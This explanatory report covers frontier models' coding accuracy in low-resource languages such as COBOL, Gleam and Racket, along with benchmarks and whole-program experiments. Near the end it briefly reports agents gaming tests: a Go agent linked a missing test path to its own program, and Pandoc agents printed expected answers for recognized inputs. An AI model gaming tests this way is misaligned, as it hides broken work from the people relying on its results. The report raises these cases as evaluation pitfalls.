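# How reliably frontier language models build complex software in low-resource programming languages

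## Low-resource languages, coding agents and the meaning of reliability

A low-resource programming language has little public code compared with Python or Java. Some are decades old and still in heavy use, such as COBOL in banking and Fortran in scientific computing. Others are small or new. Racket is a dialect of Lisp with an academic following, and Gleam is a functional language whose first stable version appeared in March 2024. Many companies also maintain private languages whose code never leaves the firm. Large language models learn to program mostly from public code, so they have had much less to learn from in any of these languages.

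A team that needs a substantial program in such a language has to decide how far to trust a frontier model, one of the most capable available, to write it or change an existing one. The software can be important. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (October 2026) reports that COBOL supports more than 40% of online banking systems. The Japanese edition of the page, OpenAI's *学習リソースの少ないプログラミング言語におけるコーディング能力の向上* (2026), also mentions Fortran's role in weather forecasting and in safety analysis for nuclear reactors. Developers and business customers had told OpenAI that coding models often struggle in these languages. People also find the systems hard to maintain because documentation is incomplete, the original developers have left, and some business rules exist only in the code.

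### How a model acquires a language

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol) in a very large collection of text and code, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. To predict code well, the model has to learn the language's grammar, the names in its standard library and the habits of its programmers. A rarely used Racket library function may appear only a handful of times in the training data, while a common Python construct appears in a great many variations.

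Some of what a model learns from one programming language carries over to others. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2026) found that pre-training on several languages together helps, especially when their syntax is similar. A low-resource language that resembles a common one therefore has an advantage that can't be measured by the amount of code written in it.

Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software runs the results, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, for example by passing tests. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of program-rebuilding tasks, explains that large test suites are appealing for this purpose because many small checks on a program's behavior give frequent, detailed feedback. This stage does not require a large amount of human-written code, but it does require tasks, tests and a working compiler or interpreter for the language.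 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release announcement for one current frontier model, credits both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of either stage goes to COBOL or Racket. *A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation* (Raihan, Newman and Zampieri, 2026) describes the language mix behind leading code models as opaque. The usual substitute is to count public code.

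### Scarcity as a matter of degree

Raihan and colleagues merged seven large public collections of code, removed exact duplicates and sorted the files by extension into 646 languages. They divided the languages into four tiers by token count, with boundaries at roughly 100 billion, 10 billion and 1 billion tokens. The High tier has 12 languages, or 1.9% of the total, and holds 74.6% of all tokens. The 49 Medium languages hold about 19% and the 122 Low languages about 5.5%. The remaining 463 languages, in the Scarce tier, hold 1.0%.

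These figures are rough. In the published table, every language's token count is its number of files multiplied by 10,000, so the percentages are effectively shares of files. The table also counts some formats as languages, including CSS, which is in the High tier, and robots.txt. Neither problem changes the overall picture, because the shares differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) uses a second measure, the number of public repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub on 2 July 2025. It also uses another class, no-resource languages, which are almost absent from a given model's training data. The two measures compare as follows.

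| Language | GitHub repositories, July 2025 | Class in Giagnorio and colleagues | Files in the seven collections | Tier in Raihan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | High-resource | 154 million | High |
| Java | 18,700,000 | High-resource | 57 million | High |
| R | 981,000 | Low-resource | 5.1 million | Medium |
| Lua | 517,000 | Low-resource | 2.3 million | Medium |
| Haskell | 155,000 | Low-resource | 1.3 million | Medium |
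| Julia | 81,000 | Low-resource | 447,000 | Low |
| Racket | 22,200 | Low-resource | 198,000 | Low |
| Gleam | 2,900 | No-resource | 1,700 | Scarce |
| MoonBit | 400 | No-resource | Absent | Absent |

The gap in repository counts is wider within the low-resource class than between its largest member, R, and Python. Python has about 22 times as many GitHub repositories as R, and R has 44 times as many as Racket. The GitHub count leaves out COBOL, but the seven collections contain about 35,000 COBOL files, or one for every 4,400 in Python. COBOL is therefore in the Scarce tier even though banks use it, because their code is private.

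A language can also lose its no-resource status as people publish more code in it. The latest known training data cutoff for any model in the study was March 2024. Before then, GitHub had only 560 repositories in Gleam and 7 in MoonBit, a new language for cloud computing. Sixteen months later, it had five times as many in Gleam. A model with more recent training data may have seen a useful amount of Gleam, but it will have seen none of a company's private language unless the company supplies the code.

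Researchers disagree about which languages count as low-resource. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation for Low-Resource and Domain-Specific...* (2024) includes Rust and R. *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*, by Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues, lists Rust and Swift alongside COBOL. *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* (2023) applied the label to the bottom seven of its 14 languages, including C#, which ranks fourth out of 646 in the taxonomy.

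*Agnostics* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to low-resource languages, defines them as those with less than 0.5% of publicly available code. By the taxonomy's figures, that would include Rust (0.3%) but not R (0.7%). *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) sorts 25 languages into three tiers instead of two, based on how many developers uploaded code in each language during the first quarter of 2026.

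The disagreement matters in practice because a good result "on low-resource languages" may rest mainly on R or Rust, which would make it of little use to a team working in COBOL. An approximate count of the language's public files or repositories is a better guide than the label.

### From a model to a coding agent

A model that answers only once writes code without finding out whether it compiles. A coding agent works in a loop, reading files, writing code, running the compiler or the program, reading the error messages and revising, sometimes for hundreds of steps. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a scaffold that lets it interact with a terminal.

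Harness is now a common name for that surrounding software. *DBCooker* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) applies the term to two widely used products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The harness determines which tools and files the model can reach, what standing instructions it gets and how long it may continue. It can also manage memory. An experimental feature in Codex lets the agent keep notes during long tasks and search earlier requirements, test results and tool outputs that no longer fit in the model's working context (InfoQ, 2026).

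The loop matters more when the model knows the language less well. If a model misremembers the name of a Fortran library routine, the mistake stays in a single answer, but an agent sees the build fail, searches the documentation and corrects the name. This requires the harness to have a compiler it can run. If the only compiler is on a mainframe that the agent cannot reach, the agent has to write code without checking whether it compiles.

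A score therefore describes a model and a harness together, and Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) ranks eight such pairings on a benchmark built from private company code. But Marie complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) that published coding results come with very little information about harness, prompts or tools, so two scores may not be comparable.

### Functions, programs and repositories

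Benchmarks differ most in the size of the task. A function-level task requires one short, self-contained function. In an example from Giagnorio and colleagues, the model must write a MoonBit function that computes the volume of a cube. It receives a description and the opening line, `fn volume_cube(l: Int) -> Int`, and only has to write the body, `return l * l * l;`. The same body would work in Java or Rust, so a model can solve the task with almost no knowledge of MoonBit.

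Such tasks are easy to translate, which makes them convenient for comparing languages, but they are poor predictors of performance on larger work. In *What's the best programming language for coding agents?*, Luu criticizes a popular comparison whose solutions averaged 109 tokens in Clojure and 70 in J, and argues that performance on trivial tasks generally does not carry over to harder ones.

In a whole-program task, the model must write a complete working program from a specification. In ProgramBench, the specification is the documentation and a copy of an existing program that the agent can run but not read. The agent must write new code that behaves the same way. One of the 200 tasks is jq, a command-line tool for filtering structured data. The agent might run jq on a small file, write code to reproduce the output, and then move on to the next option in the manual. The original programs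 have a median of 8,635 lines of code in 50 files. OpenAI's MultiLangBench is more relevant here because it specifies the language. The model must build a database engine compatible with SQLite, a widely used database, from scratch in each of 20 languages.

A repository-level task is a change to an existing project of many files. For example, a team might want a billing system to round one class of invoice differently while every other invoice stays the same to the cent. Writing the new rule is a small part of the job. The agent also has to find every place where the old rule applies, including places that no document mentions, without changing anything else. Specific Labs drew tasks of this kind from real firms, covering billing, tax calculation and the migration of customers. Software migration, which moves an existing system to another language, produces a largely new program, and OpenAI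 tests it separately for COBOL.

### What the scores measure

Nearly all these benchmarks grade programs by running tests. A test gives the program an input and compares the output with the correct result. Hidden tests are tests that the model cannot read. An agent that could see the expected answers could write code that produces only those answers. For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues had another agent probe each original program and record its behavior as tests, with a median of 770 per task. They discarded any test that the original program did not pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass.

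Test results can be scored in more than one way. The strict measure, pass@1, is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, where solving a task means passing every test (a full pass). The lenient measure, test pass rate, is the average share of a task's tests that pass. Giagnorio and colleagues give the example of a task with four tests, where a solution that passes three of them gets zero on pass@1 and 75% on test pass rate. They ran every task ten times because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

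Headlines tend to report the lenient figure. *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026) gives an average test pass rate. If each of the 20 languages has equal weight, an average of 87.4% could mean that all 20 database engines fail about an eighth of their tests, or that 17 pass every test and three pass only 16%. A team would make very different decisions in those two cases.

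A high pass rate on a single program can mislead in a similar way. Imagine a database engine with 1,000 tests, of which 900 query data in memory and 100 save the data, close the file and open it again. An engine that fails to write its files correctly would pass 90% of the tests but lose everything its users store. The percentage depends on how many tests each feature has, and a feature that everything else relies on, such as saving data, may have few. Yang and colleagues warn that even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed does not reliably track the share of functionality that works.

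Small, scattered faults also add up. If a nightly job relies on 20 separate behaviors and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole job has about a 12% chance of running correctly. Real faults cluster, so the true figure could be much higher, but passing 90% of the tests does not mean that 90% of the work gets done.

A program that passes every test may still fail on other inputs, because tests cover only a finite number of them. ProgramBench does not measure speed or memory use, so a program could pass while running orders of magnitude slower than the original. Changes to existing code must also be acceptable to the people responsible for it. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades changes against criteria for whether they are fit to merge into the project, and gives zero to any solution that fails a blocking criterion. The company reports that models still struggle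 to infer what users intend and to respect unwritten constraints. Old COBOL systems contain many such constraints.

### Three skills in "designing software"

When people say that a model can or cannot design software, they usually treat three skills as one: choosing an architecture, implementing it in a particular language, and finding and fixing faults. A model can be strong in one and weak in another, and benchmarks test them to different degrees.

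Architecture covers the decisions that shape a program before much code exists, such as how to divide it into parts, which data structures represent its main objects, and how it should detect and report errors. Much of this knowledge applies across languages, so a shortage of Racket code should harm a model's architectural decisions less than its ability to write Racket. Some models are still weak at architecture. In ProgramBench's May 2026 results, which are now out of date, even the solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests had a median of three files, compared with 15 in the human-written originals. Code packed into so few files can behave correctly and still be very hard to maintain.

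Scarce training data should most affect a model's ability to express a solution in the language. ProgramBench barely tests this ability, because the models could choose their language and mostly chose Python, Rust or Go. Function-level tests isolate it better. The models that Giagnorio and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, have also been superseded, but their errors are still informative. In Gleam and MoonBit, most failed solutions had syntax errors. In the low-resource group, from R down to Racket, syntax errors typically accounted for fewer than 10% of failures, and the rest were programs that crashed or gave wrong results. Compilers and interpreters report syntax errors immediately, which gives an agent something to work on, but they may not detect a wrong calculation.

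Finding faults depends on whether the agent keeps checking its own work, as well as on its tools. In 98.1% of the 1,800 ProgramBench runs, agents submitted their program before reaching a limit on time or steps. None of those programs achieved a full pass. Newer models do better, but an agent's decision to submit a program is still weak evidence that the program works.

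## How far accuracy falls when training data is scarce, and why

Measuring how scarce training data affects accuracy requires giving the same models the same problems in common and rare languages, so that only the language changes. Giagnorio and colleagues built such a test for nine languages, from Python down to Gleam and MoonBit.

### The same problems in nine languages

The test has 736 function-level problems in each language. Of these, 509 come from HumanEval and MBPP, two older collections of mostly easy Python exercises. The other 227 form a new set, McEval-Hard. To build it, the researchers took the problems labelled "hard" in a 40-language benchmark and removed duplicates, problems without tests and problems that made sense in only one language.

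Nobody had translated these problems into Gleam or MoonBit, so two of the researchers did, starting from drafts by ChatGPT. The draft tests needed major repairs because ChatGPT was so weak in both languages. Gleam's creator later checked a random sample of 50 translations and found no major faults.

Four models then attempted every problem without documentation, examples or a compiler. The table gives their pass@1 on McEval-Hard, in percent.

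| Language | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 77.7 | 88.9 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Java | 59.3 | 86.4 | 72.6 | 64.7 |
| R | 55.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 | 40.3 |
| Lua | 65.4 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 54.5 |
| Haskell | 53.8 | 84.0 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| Julia | 52.4 | 73.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Racket | 32.3 | 52.1 | 33.0 | 28.2 |
| Gleam | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MoonBit | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

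Newer models have replaced all four, so the table is useful for showing the pattern of decline, not for predicting today's scores. Pass@1 was about 59–89% in the high-resource languages, 27–84% in the low-resource ones and 0–1% in the no-resource ones. Accuracy declines gradually and unevenly from Python to Racket, then drops sharply between Racket and Gleam.

The decline also depends heavily on the model. In Haskell, o3-mini came within five points of its Python score, while Qwen 3 lost 43 points. The gap between the best and worst models was 19 points in Python and 57 in Haskell. The choice of model therefore matters more for a team working in a rare language than for one working in Python.

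The gap between common and rare languages widens on harder problems. On HumanEval, o3-mini solved 97% of the problems in Python and 80% in Racket. On McEval-Hard, its score fell to 89% in Python and 52% in Racket. A trial on easy problems can therefore make a rare language look safer to use than it is. The effect is more extreme in the no-resource languages, where scores on the easy exercises reached 20% in Gleam and 18% in MoonBit, mostly on problems as simple as adding two numbers.

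Part of the gap may come from contamination, the presence of a test's problems or solutions in a model's training data. Python solutions to HumanEval and MBPP have circulated since 2021, whereas the Gleam and MoonBit versions are new. Memorized answers may therefore raise a model's Python score above its actual skill.

### Mainstream languages and more recent models

In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) reduced the risk that models had seen the problems in training by using only programming-contest problems published between February and May 2025, after the models' estimated training cutoffs. Each solution reads text input and prints an answer, so one set of tests can grade all 12 languages. The researchers ran 24 openly available models and inspected about 500 problems by hand, finding none that favored a particular language.

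All 12 languages are widely used, so the results do not extend directly to COBOL or Racket. Even among them, average pass@1 was 48% in Python, about 44% in Java and C++, and less than 29% in Scala. Python's lead came from the weaker models. The three strongest did about as well in C++ as in Python. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored between 66% and 72% in ten of the 12 languages, but 57% in C# and 54% in Scala.

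Models' Python scores were a poor guide to their scores in other languages. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 74% in Python and GPT-OSS-120B scored 71%, but in Rust Qwen3-235B-Thinking fell to 48% while GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 71%.

Those models date from 2025 and include none of the proprietary systems that lead the field. Newer models have been tested, but many benchmarks give each language its own tasks, which makes the languages hard to compare. *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a repository-level benchmark, tested models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The average success rate ranged from 12.7% in JavaScript to 37.1% in Java. JavaScript has an enormous amount of public code, so scarcity can't explain its low score. The projects behind the JavaScript tasks may be harder to work on.

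OpenAI's MultiLangBench holds the task constant across 20 languages, and Daws reports that GPT-6 Astra averages 87.4% on it. That average is high enough to rule out a general collapse in accuracy, and near-zero scores no longer describe what a frontier model can do in most of these languages. If the languages have equal weight, the model can have scored zero in at most two of them and below 50% in at most five. The result comes from a coding agent and uses the lenient measure, so it does not show how much of the single-attempt gap has closed.

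Grading errors can also look like differences between languages. In a comparison Luu describes, one test failed because it tried to run a program at a file path that did not exist. The agent working in Go then created a link from that path to its own program. From then on, the test ran the Go program whichever language it was supposed to grade. Rust appeared to have failures only because its turn came before Go's.

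### Five ways that scarcity could cause errors

A shortage of public code and documentation could lower accuracy in several ways, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

The best-tested cause is unfamiliar syntax. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's failed solutions in Gleam and MoonBit had syntax errors, as did 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. Giagnorio and colleagues then trained open models further on public Gleam and MoonBit code, after which syntax errors made up less than 20% of failures for every model in both languages. The extra exposure removed most of these errors, so a lack of exposure very likely caused them.

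COBOL once showed the same weakness. Gordon-Hall (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL*, converted 146 HumanEval problems into COBOL and called the result COBOLEval. GPT-4, then a leading model, solved 8.9% of them, compared with 67% of the Python originals. Only 48% of its programs compiled. One failed on a test for even numbers:

```cobol
*> GPT-4's version
IF I MOD 2 = 0

*> Valid COBOL
IF FUNCTION MOD(I, 2) = 0
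```

These scores are now out of date, and even at the time they understated what GPT-4 could do. COBOL requires a program to declare all its variables in advance, in sections that follow a fixed order. To let the models write from beginning to end, one version of the prompt put two of those sections in the wrong order, and the grading software swapped them back afterwards. Gordon-Hall points out that a model would have seen few programs laid out like that. The results also show that code that compiles can still be wrong. CodeLlama-34b, an open model, produced code that compiled 79% of the time but was correct only 2% of the time.

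GPT-4's mistake has a second possible cause, which is borrowing from better-known languages. `I MOD 2` is correct in Pascal and Visual Basic. When a model has seen little of the target language, the most probable next token may come from a language that resembles it. Gleam invites this kind of error because it has braces and function headers like Rust's but no `if` statement and no `return`:

```gleam
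// Plausible to a Rust or JavaScript programmer, but not valid Gleam
if stock == 0 { return "sold out" }

// Gleam
case stock {
  0 -> "sold out"
  _ -> "available"
}
```

A compiler catches that mistake at once, but other borrowed habits produce code that runs. In most popular languages `items[0]` is the first item in a list, but Lua normally counts from one, so the same expression returns an empty value and the program may carry on. Names can also mislead. A Python list corresponds to an `Array` in MoonBit, and a Python array corresponds to a `FixedArray`. Borrowing would help explain why failures in low-resource languages are mostly crashes and wrong results instead of syntax errors, but this is still conjecture because the nine-language study did not trace errors to the languages they may have come from.

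Invented library functions are a third possibility. A model that has seen `string-trim` and `string-split` in Racket may well call `string-reverse`, which follows the same pattern but is not part of the main Racket language. The correct code converts the string to a list of characters, reverses the list and converts it back. The nine-language study can't show how common this error is, because Giagnorio and colleagues divided failures into code that does not parse and code that parses but then crashes or fails a test. A call to a nonexistent function parses, so it falls into the second class, along with errors such as a wrong formula.

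A model may also mix versions of a language. Decades of public Fortran code contain two layouts. The older fixed layout marks comments with a `C` in the first column and starts statements in the seventh, while the modern free layout marks comments with an exclamation mark and lets statements start anywhere. A file that mixes the two will not compile. New languages, by contrast, change faster than models do. MoonBit gained a feature called virtual packages in May 2025, more than a year after the latest known training cutoff in the study. The researchers raised outdated usage as a risk and kept older code out of their own training data, but they did not measure how many errors it caused.

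The last possible explanation is that models get too few reinforcement-learning tasks in rare languages, or more broadly too little training in how to reason about problems in them. The most striking evidence comes from Rust, which has about a million GitHub repositories. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, solved 64.4% of the Multi-LCB problems in Python but 2.8% in Rust. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is the same size but not specialized for reasoning, solved 27.5% in Python and 24.7% in Rust.

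A lack of public Rust code can't account for a score of 2.8%. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that the later training of such models concentrated on Python. The comparison is between two finished models that differ in many ways, so it isn't a controlled test. An experiment with a single model gives their explanation some support. In the 2026 version of *AutoCodeBench*, Chou, Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on problems in 20 languages raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's average score on their own benchmark from 35.8% to 41.6%. The gain shows that training on such problems helps, but not that a shortage of them causes the weaker performance in any particular rare language.

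### What a language gains from its relatives

Borrowing from other languages can also produce correct code. Much of what a programmer knows about loops, sorting or text processing applies in many languages, and a model has less to learn when the grammar and names are also familiar.

In seven of eight comparisons on the easy exercises, the models in the nine-language study did better in MoonBit than in Gleam, even though Gleam had far more public code before the latest known training cutoff. Giagnorio and colleagues note that MoonBit's function headers look much like Rust's, which may have helped with trivial tasks such as the cube-volume function. On McEval-Hard, MoonBit's advantage disappeared, and the models scored about 1% or less in both languages. The resemblance to Rust was enough for a one-line formula but did not give the models the grammar and library knowledge that longer functions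 need.

Lua and R show a similar pattern among languages with more repositories. R has almost twice as many repositories as Lua, but the models scored higher in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons. The researchers suggest that Lua's greater similarity to Python may be the reason. The exception was o3-mini, which scored 80% in R and 69% in Lua on McEval-Hard. Julia, which also resembles Python, has half as many repositories as Haskell, but the two Qwen models did much better in Julia on every set of problems. o3-mini did better in Haskell on two of the three sets, possibly because a stronger model depends less on a language's similarity to Python.

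None of these comparisons separates the effect of resemblance from that of other differences between the languages. Lua, for instance, is deliberately small, so models have less to learn. The pre-training experiments in *Scaling Laws for Code* are more direct evidence that similar syntax helps. Nobody can yet estimate how many extra repositories would help as much as having a close relative.

### Why Elixir appeared to beat Python

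The best-known counterexample to this pattern is Elixir, a functional language popular for web services. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu et al., 2025) tested more than 30 models on 3,920 problems in 20 languages. At least one model found a correct solution for 97.5% of the Elixir problems, compared with 63.3% of the Python problems. Individual models also scored higher in Elixir. Claude Opus 4, for example, solved 80.3% of the problems in Elixir and 40.3% in Python.

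Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI* attributes Elixir's scores to the language's design. Elixir's data is immutable, so a function can't change a value that another part of the program holds, and a model can understand a piece of code without reading everything around it. Examples in Elixir documentation can run as tests, which makes them more likely to be correct. The language has stayed on version 1 since 2014, so old training examples still work. These explanations are plausible, and the last fits the worry about mixed versions. But they explain the scores only if the Elixir problems were as hard as the Python problems.

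The researchers used different problems for the two groups of languages and made them in different ways. For Python and five other languages, a language model turned real code into a solution with tests, then wrote a problem to match. The other 14 languages had too little varied code for this, so the researchers translated unused problems from the first group, using Python problems for Elixir, Racket, R, Ruby, Julia and Swift.

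To remove easy problems, the researchers then had a smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempt each problem ten times, and they discarded any that it solved every time. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems. The filter works only if the smaller model knows the language. Suppose the model always solves a trivial problem in Python but makes a syntax error one time in five in Elixir. It then has only an 11% chance of solving the Elixir version ten times in a row, so the problem will probably stay in the Elixir set.

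Chou and colleagues first described weak filtering of easy problems as a likely explanation for the high scores in low-resource languages. In the 2026 version of their paper, they state outright that the filter performed poorly in these languages and left in many problems that are trivial for the best models. In the blog post *AutoCodeBench*, Huang adds that translating the problems may also have changed their difficulty.

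AutoCodeBench's Racket problems also came from Python and went through the same filter. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on them (37.2%) than on the Python problems (33.7%). On McEval-Hard, where the problems are identical in both languages, it scored 32.3% in Racket and 77.7% in Python. AutoCodeBench scores therefore can't be used to rank languages by how well a model can program in them.

But the filter probably explains only part of Elixir's lead. If the discarded Python problems were restored and the models solved every one, Python's 63.3% would rise to about 73%. Defective problems could explain another part. Human reviewers judged only 83.5% of the Python problems sound, and the most common fault was an incomplete description, such as one that omitted a function name the tests required. If no model could solve any of the defective problems, excluding them would bring Python to about 83%.

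That still leaves a gap of roughly 15 points. The remaining problems may have been easier to begin with, translation may have simplified them, or Elixir may really be easier for models. The reviewers checked none of the translated languages, so the published data can't separate these explanations.

Other evidence that models do especially well in Elixir is weak. On AutoCodeBench-Lite, a smaller edition of the benchmark that leaves out problems solved by most models or by almost none, Claude Opus 4 scores 9 points higher in Elixir than in Python, down from 40 on the full benchmark. However, selecting problems this way would narrow almost any gap. Thomas, in *aoc 2025 llm benchmark elixir*, gave ten newer models the same five days of December 2025 puzzles in Elixir and several other languages. Two models dropped out of the Elixir round on the first day's puzzles, and Thomas remarks that models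 do not always handle the language's idioms cleanly. Five days of puzzles are too few to establish whether models have an advantage in Elixir.

Immutability doesn't reliably help either. Haskell has it too, yet GPT-4o and both Qwen models did worse in Haskell than in Lua on every problem set in the nine-language study.

AutoCodeBench is more trustworthy for comparing models on the same problems. Chou and colleagues found that five models with similar overall scores differed by at most 3.1 points across four popular languages, but by up to 6.3 points across Racket, Shell, Elixir and TypeScript, which they class as low-resource. This agrees with the much larger differences between models in Haskell. Overall rankings are therefore a less reliable guide to how models perform in rare languages than in popular ones.

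### Placing a new language

A team can use these results to estimate where its language belongs before paying for a trial. The first step is to count the public code in that language. GitHub's search can list repositories by language, and a search by file extension will find code in a language the site does not recognize. The count should exclude copies and dialects the team does not use.

Racket, with about 22,000 repositories, is the language with the fewest repositories in which the four older models solved more than a quarter of the hard problems. In Gleam, which had 560 repositories before the latest known training cutoff, they solved at most 1%. The study includes no language between those counts, which differ 40-fold, so accuracy in a language with 5,000 repositories could be close to either result. For such a language, the next two steps matter more.

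The second step is to find the well-known language most similar to the team's. A practical method is to take a typical page of the team's code and mark every line that would make no sense in the well-known language after a simple change of keywords. If few lines are marked, the model can reuse much of what it learned from that language. The team should also list constructs that look the same in both languages but behave differently, such as the index of a list's first element or which values count as false. A compiler may accept these mistakes, so the list will also be useful in code review.

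The third step is to compare the date of the language's last major change with the model's training cutoff. The model can learn the current version only from code written between those dates, so that is the code to count. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and Gleam's version 1 came out the following March, so the data contained no stable Gleam code. By mid-2025, Giagnorio and colleagues could collect code from 2,159 Gleam repositories created since that release, and a newer model may have seen that code. If a model's developer does not publish a cutoff, the team can ask the model for short programs that use features from successive releases and see at which release the programs stop compiling.

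COBOL shows why all three steps are necessary. The first two both give reason for caution, because little COBOL code is public and no popular language has the same fixed-length data declarations. COBOL is old enough that sudden changes are unlikely, but its dialects cause a similar problem. COBOLEval used the free GnuCOBOL compiler, so a bank that runs IBM's compiler should count examples in IBM's dialect and test on that compiler.

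A company's private language starts with no training examples, so a model's accuracy depends on how closely the language resembles ones it was trained on. If the language is mostly Java with some added commands, a model may write the ordinary parts well and guess at the commands. If the grammar is the company's own, the older results suggest that most unaided attempts will not parse, and the team should plan to supply documentation, examples and a working compiler from the start.

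## Judging from tests in which a model builds a whole program

Models lose accuracy in rare languages when they get only one attempt, but a coding agent may recover much of it by compiling and correcting its code. A whole program, however, has far more places to go wrong, and its parts have to work together. Experiments from 2026 with database engines, a decompressor, a document converter and chess engines give some evidence of which effect is larger.

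### A database engine in 20 languages

The largest of these tests is MultiLangBench, which OpenAI published in October 2026. In it, a model builds a SQLite-compatible database engine in each of 20 languages.

To answer even a simple query such as `SELECT name FROM staff WHERE pay > 500 ORDER BY name`, such an engine has to parse the command, find the table, compare each `pay` value with 500 and sort the matching rows. Some of this is awkward in COBOL, because a program declares the maximum size of each array in advance, while a database has to accept however many rows its users store.

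OpenAI reports the following averages across the 20 languages.

| Model | Average test pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.77% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.04% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.39% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 73% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra failed 13%, so a team that gave up after trying an earlier model on its rare language has good reason to try again. The version number alone is a poor basis for choosing a model, because GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra are 47 points apart.

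The two leading models' average scores differ by only 0.35 points. If every language counts equally, a seven-point difference in one language could produce that gap, so the average gives a team no reason to prefer either model.

The average also doesn't show how many of the 20 engines passed every test. Vetto avoids this in its own program-rebuilding benchmark by listing fully solved tasks, near misses and the average reward separately. A team that works in one language needs that language's score, and preferably a list of failed tests.

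### What a famous design leaves untested

SQLite's source code is public, and its developers have documented its file format and internal structure in detail. A model trained on a large collection of public code has very likely seen both, so it doesn't have to work out how to divide the engine into parts. In SQLite, one part parses the SQL, another turns it into a small internal program, and another stores the rows in tree structures on disk.

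Success on MultiLangBench shows that a model can implement a known design in a rare language. It is much weaker evidence that the model could design software with no public precedent. The results are a fair guide for a company that wants a standard scheduling algorithm in Fortran, but not for one that needs software for pricing rules that exist nowhere else.

The task still requires more than recall. SQLite is also one of the 200 programs in ProgramBench, and Vetto argues that a model may have seen a program's source in training and still be unable to reconstruct it from its behavior. The company compares this to the "Reversal Curse", the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that go from B to A. The MultiLangBench scores are consistent with this argument, since GPT-5.6 Sol had very likely seen SQLite's code too, yet its engines failed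 nearly three-quarters of the tests.

### A decompressor and a document converter

Luu ran two smaller experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, using Codex as the harness. In the first, agents wrote a complete decoder for zstd, a widely used compression format. They had the published specification and its list of corrections, but no internet access and no tests. Luu told them to ignore speed and then ran each program on 34 hidden test cases.

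The agents worked at two effort settings, medium and ultra, which differ in how much work an agent does before it stops. At medium effort, the agents mostly wrote better and cheaper decoders in popular dynamic languages, which check types while the program runs, than in static languages, which check types beforehand. At ultra effort that pattern did not hold, and the best results were in a couple of static languages. The agents did poorly in assembly and the relatively obscure languages.

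Luu found that models tended to produce more correct and cheaper decoders in more popular languages. The correlation was only weak to moderate, so it can't predict the score of any one language.

Clojure, a dialect of Lisp, shows how a single trap can dominate a score. Clojure usually runs on the Java platform, where a byte is a number from −128 to 127. A decompressor constantly handles byte values up to 255, and the obvious conversion rejects anything above 127:

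```clojure
(byte 200)            ; stops with an error
(unchecked-byte 200)  ; keeps the same eight bits, read as -56
```

This conversion caused test failures in 36 of the 40 Clojure decoders written at medium effort, but in only 5 of 40 at ultra effort. The drop suggests that extra effort can prevent many of these failures, at a higher price. The mistake resembles older models' failures in low-resource languages, where the code usually parsed but then crashed or gave a wrong result.

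Ultra scores were close to the maximum in many languages, even though the same model averaged 27% on MultiLangBench. The comparison is rough because the languages, tests and settings differ. Still, a decoder for one precisely specified format is a much smaller job than a database engine, so success with a small program may not carry over to a large one.

The second experiment used Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats such as Markdown and LaTeX. Luu adapted the ProgramBench version of the task by letting agents see the benchmark's tests and grading them on separate hidden tests. Relatively obscure languages again tended to do poorly. Assembly did much worse than it had with zstd, and Clojure did much better. Most of the ultra runs took more than 12 hours.

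Several agents passed all the visible tests with code too brittle to be useful, and some programs recognized a test's input and printed the expected answer. When Luu told the agents that hidden tests would decide their grade, their scores fell on the visible tests and rose on the hidden ones. This warning is easy to add and worth including whenever an agent can read some of the tests.

The hidden tests missed memory errors, which a quick check found in every C version of the Pandoc program and in all but one of the C++ versions. In one C program, a truncated LaTeX table could make the program read memory out of bounds. Luu estimates that finding and fixing such errors would raise the cost of the C and C++ versions well above that of the Rust version. So a language with abundant public code isn't necessarily the cheapest choice when security matters.

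Luu doesn't treat the two tasks as a ranking of languages. Setting up a fair comparison required fixing more than a hundred faults, and more probably remain. The results don't explain why popular languages did better. Before running the tests, Luu guessed that AI companies put much less effort, perhaps none, into reinforcement-learning tasks for obscure languages. Either that or a shortage of public code in those languages would fit the results.

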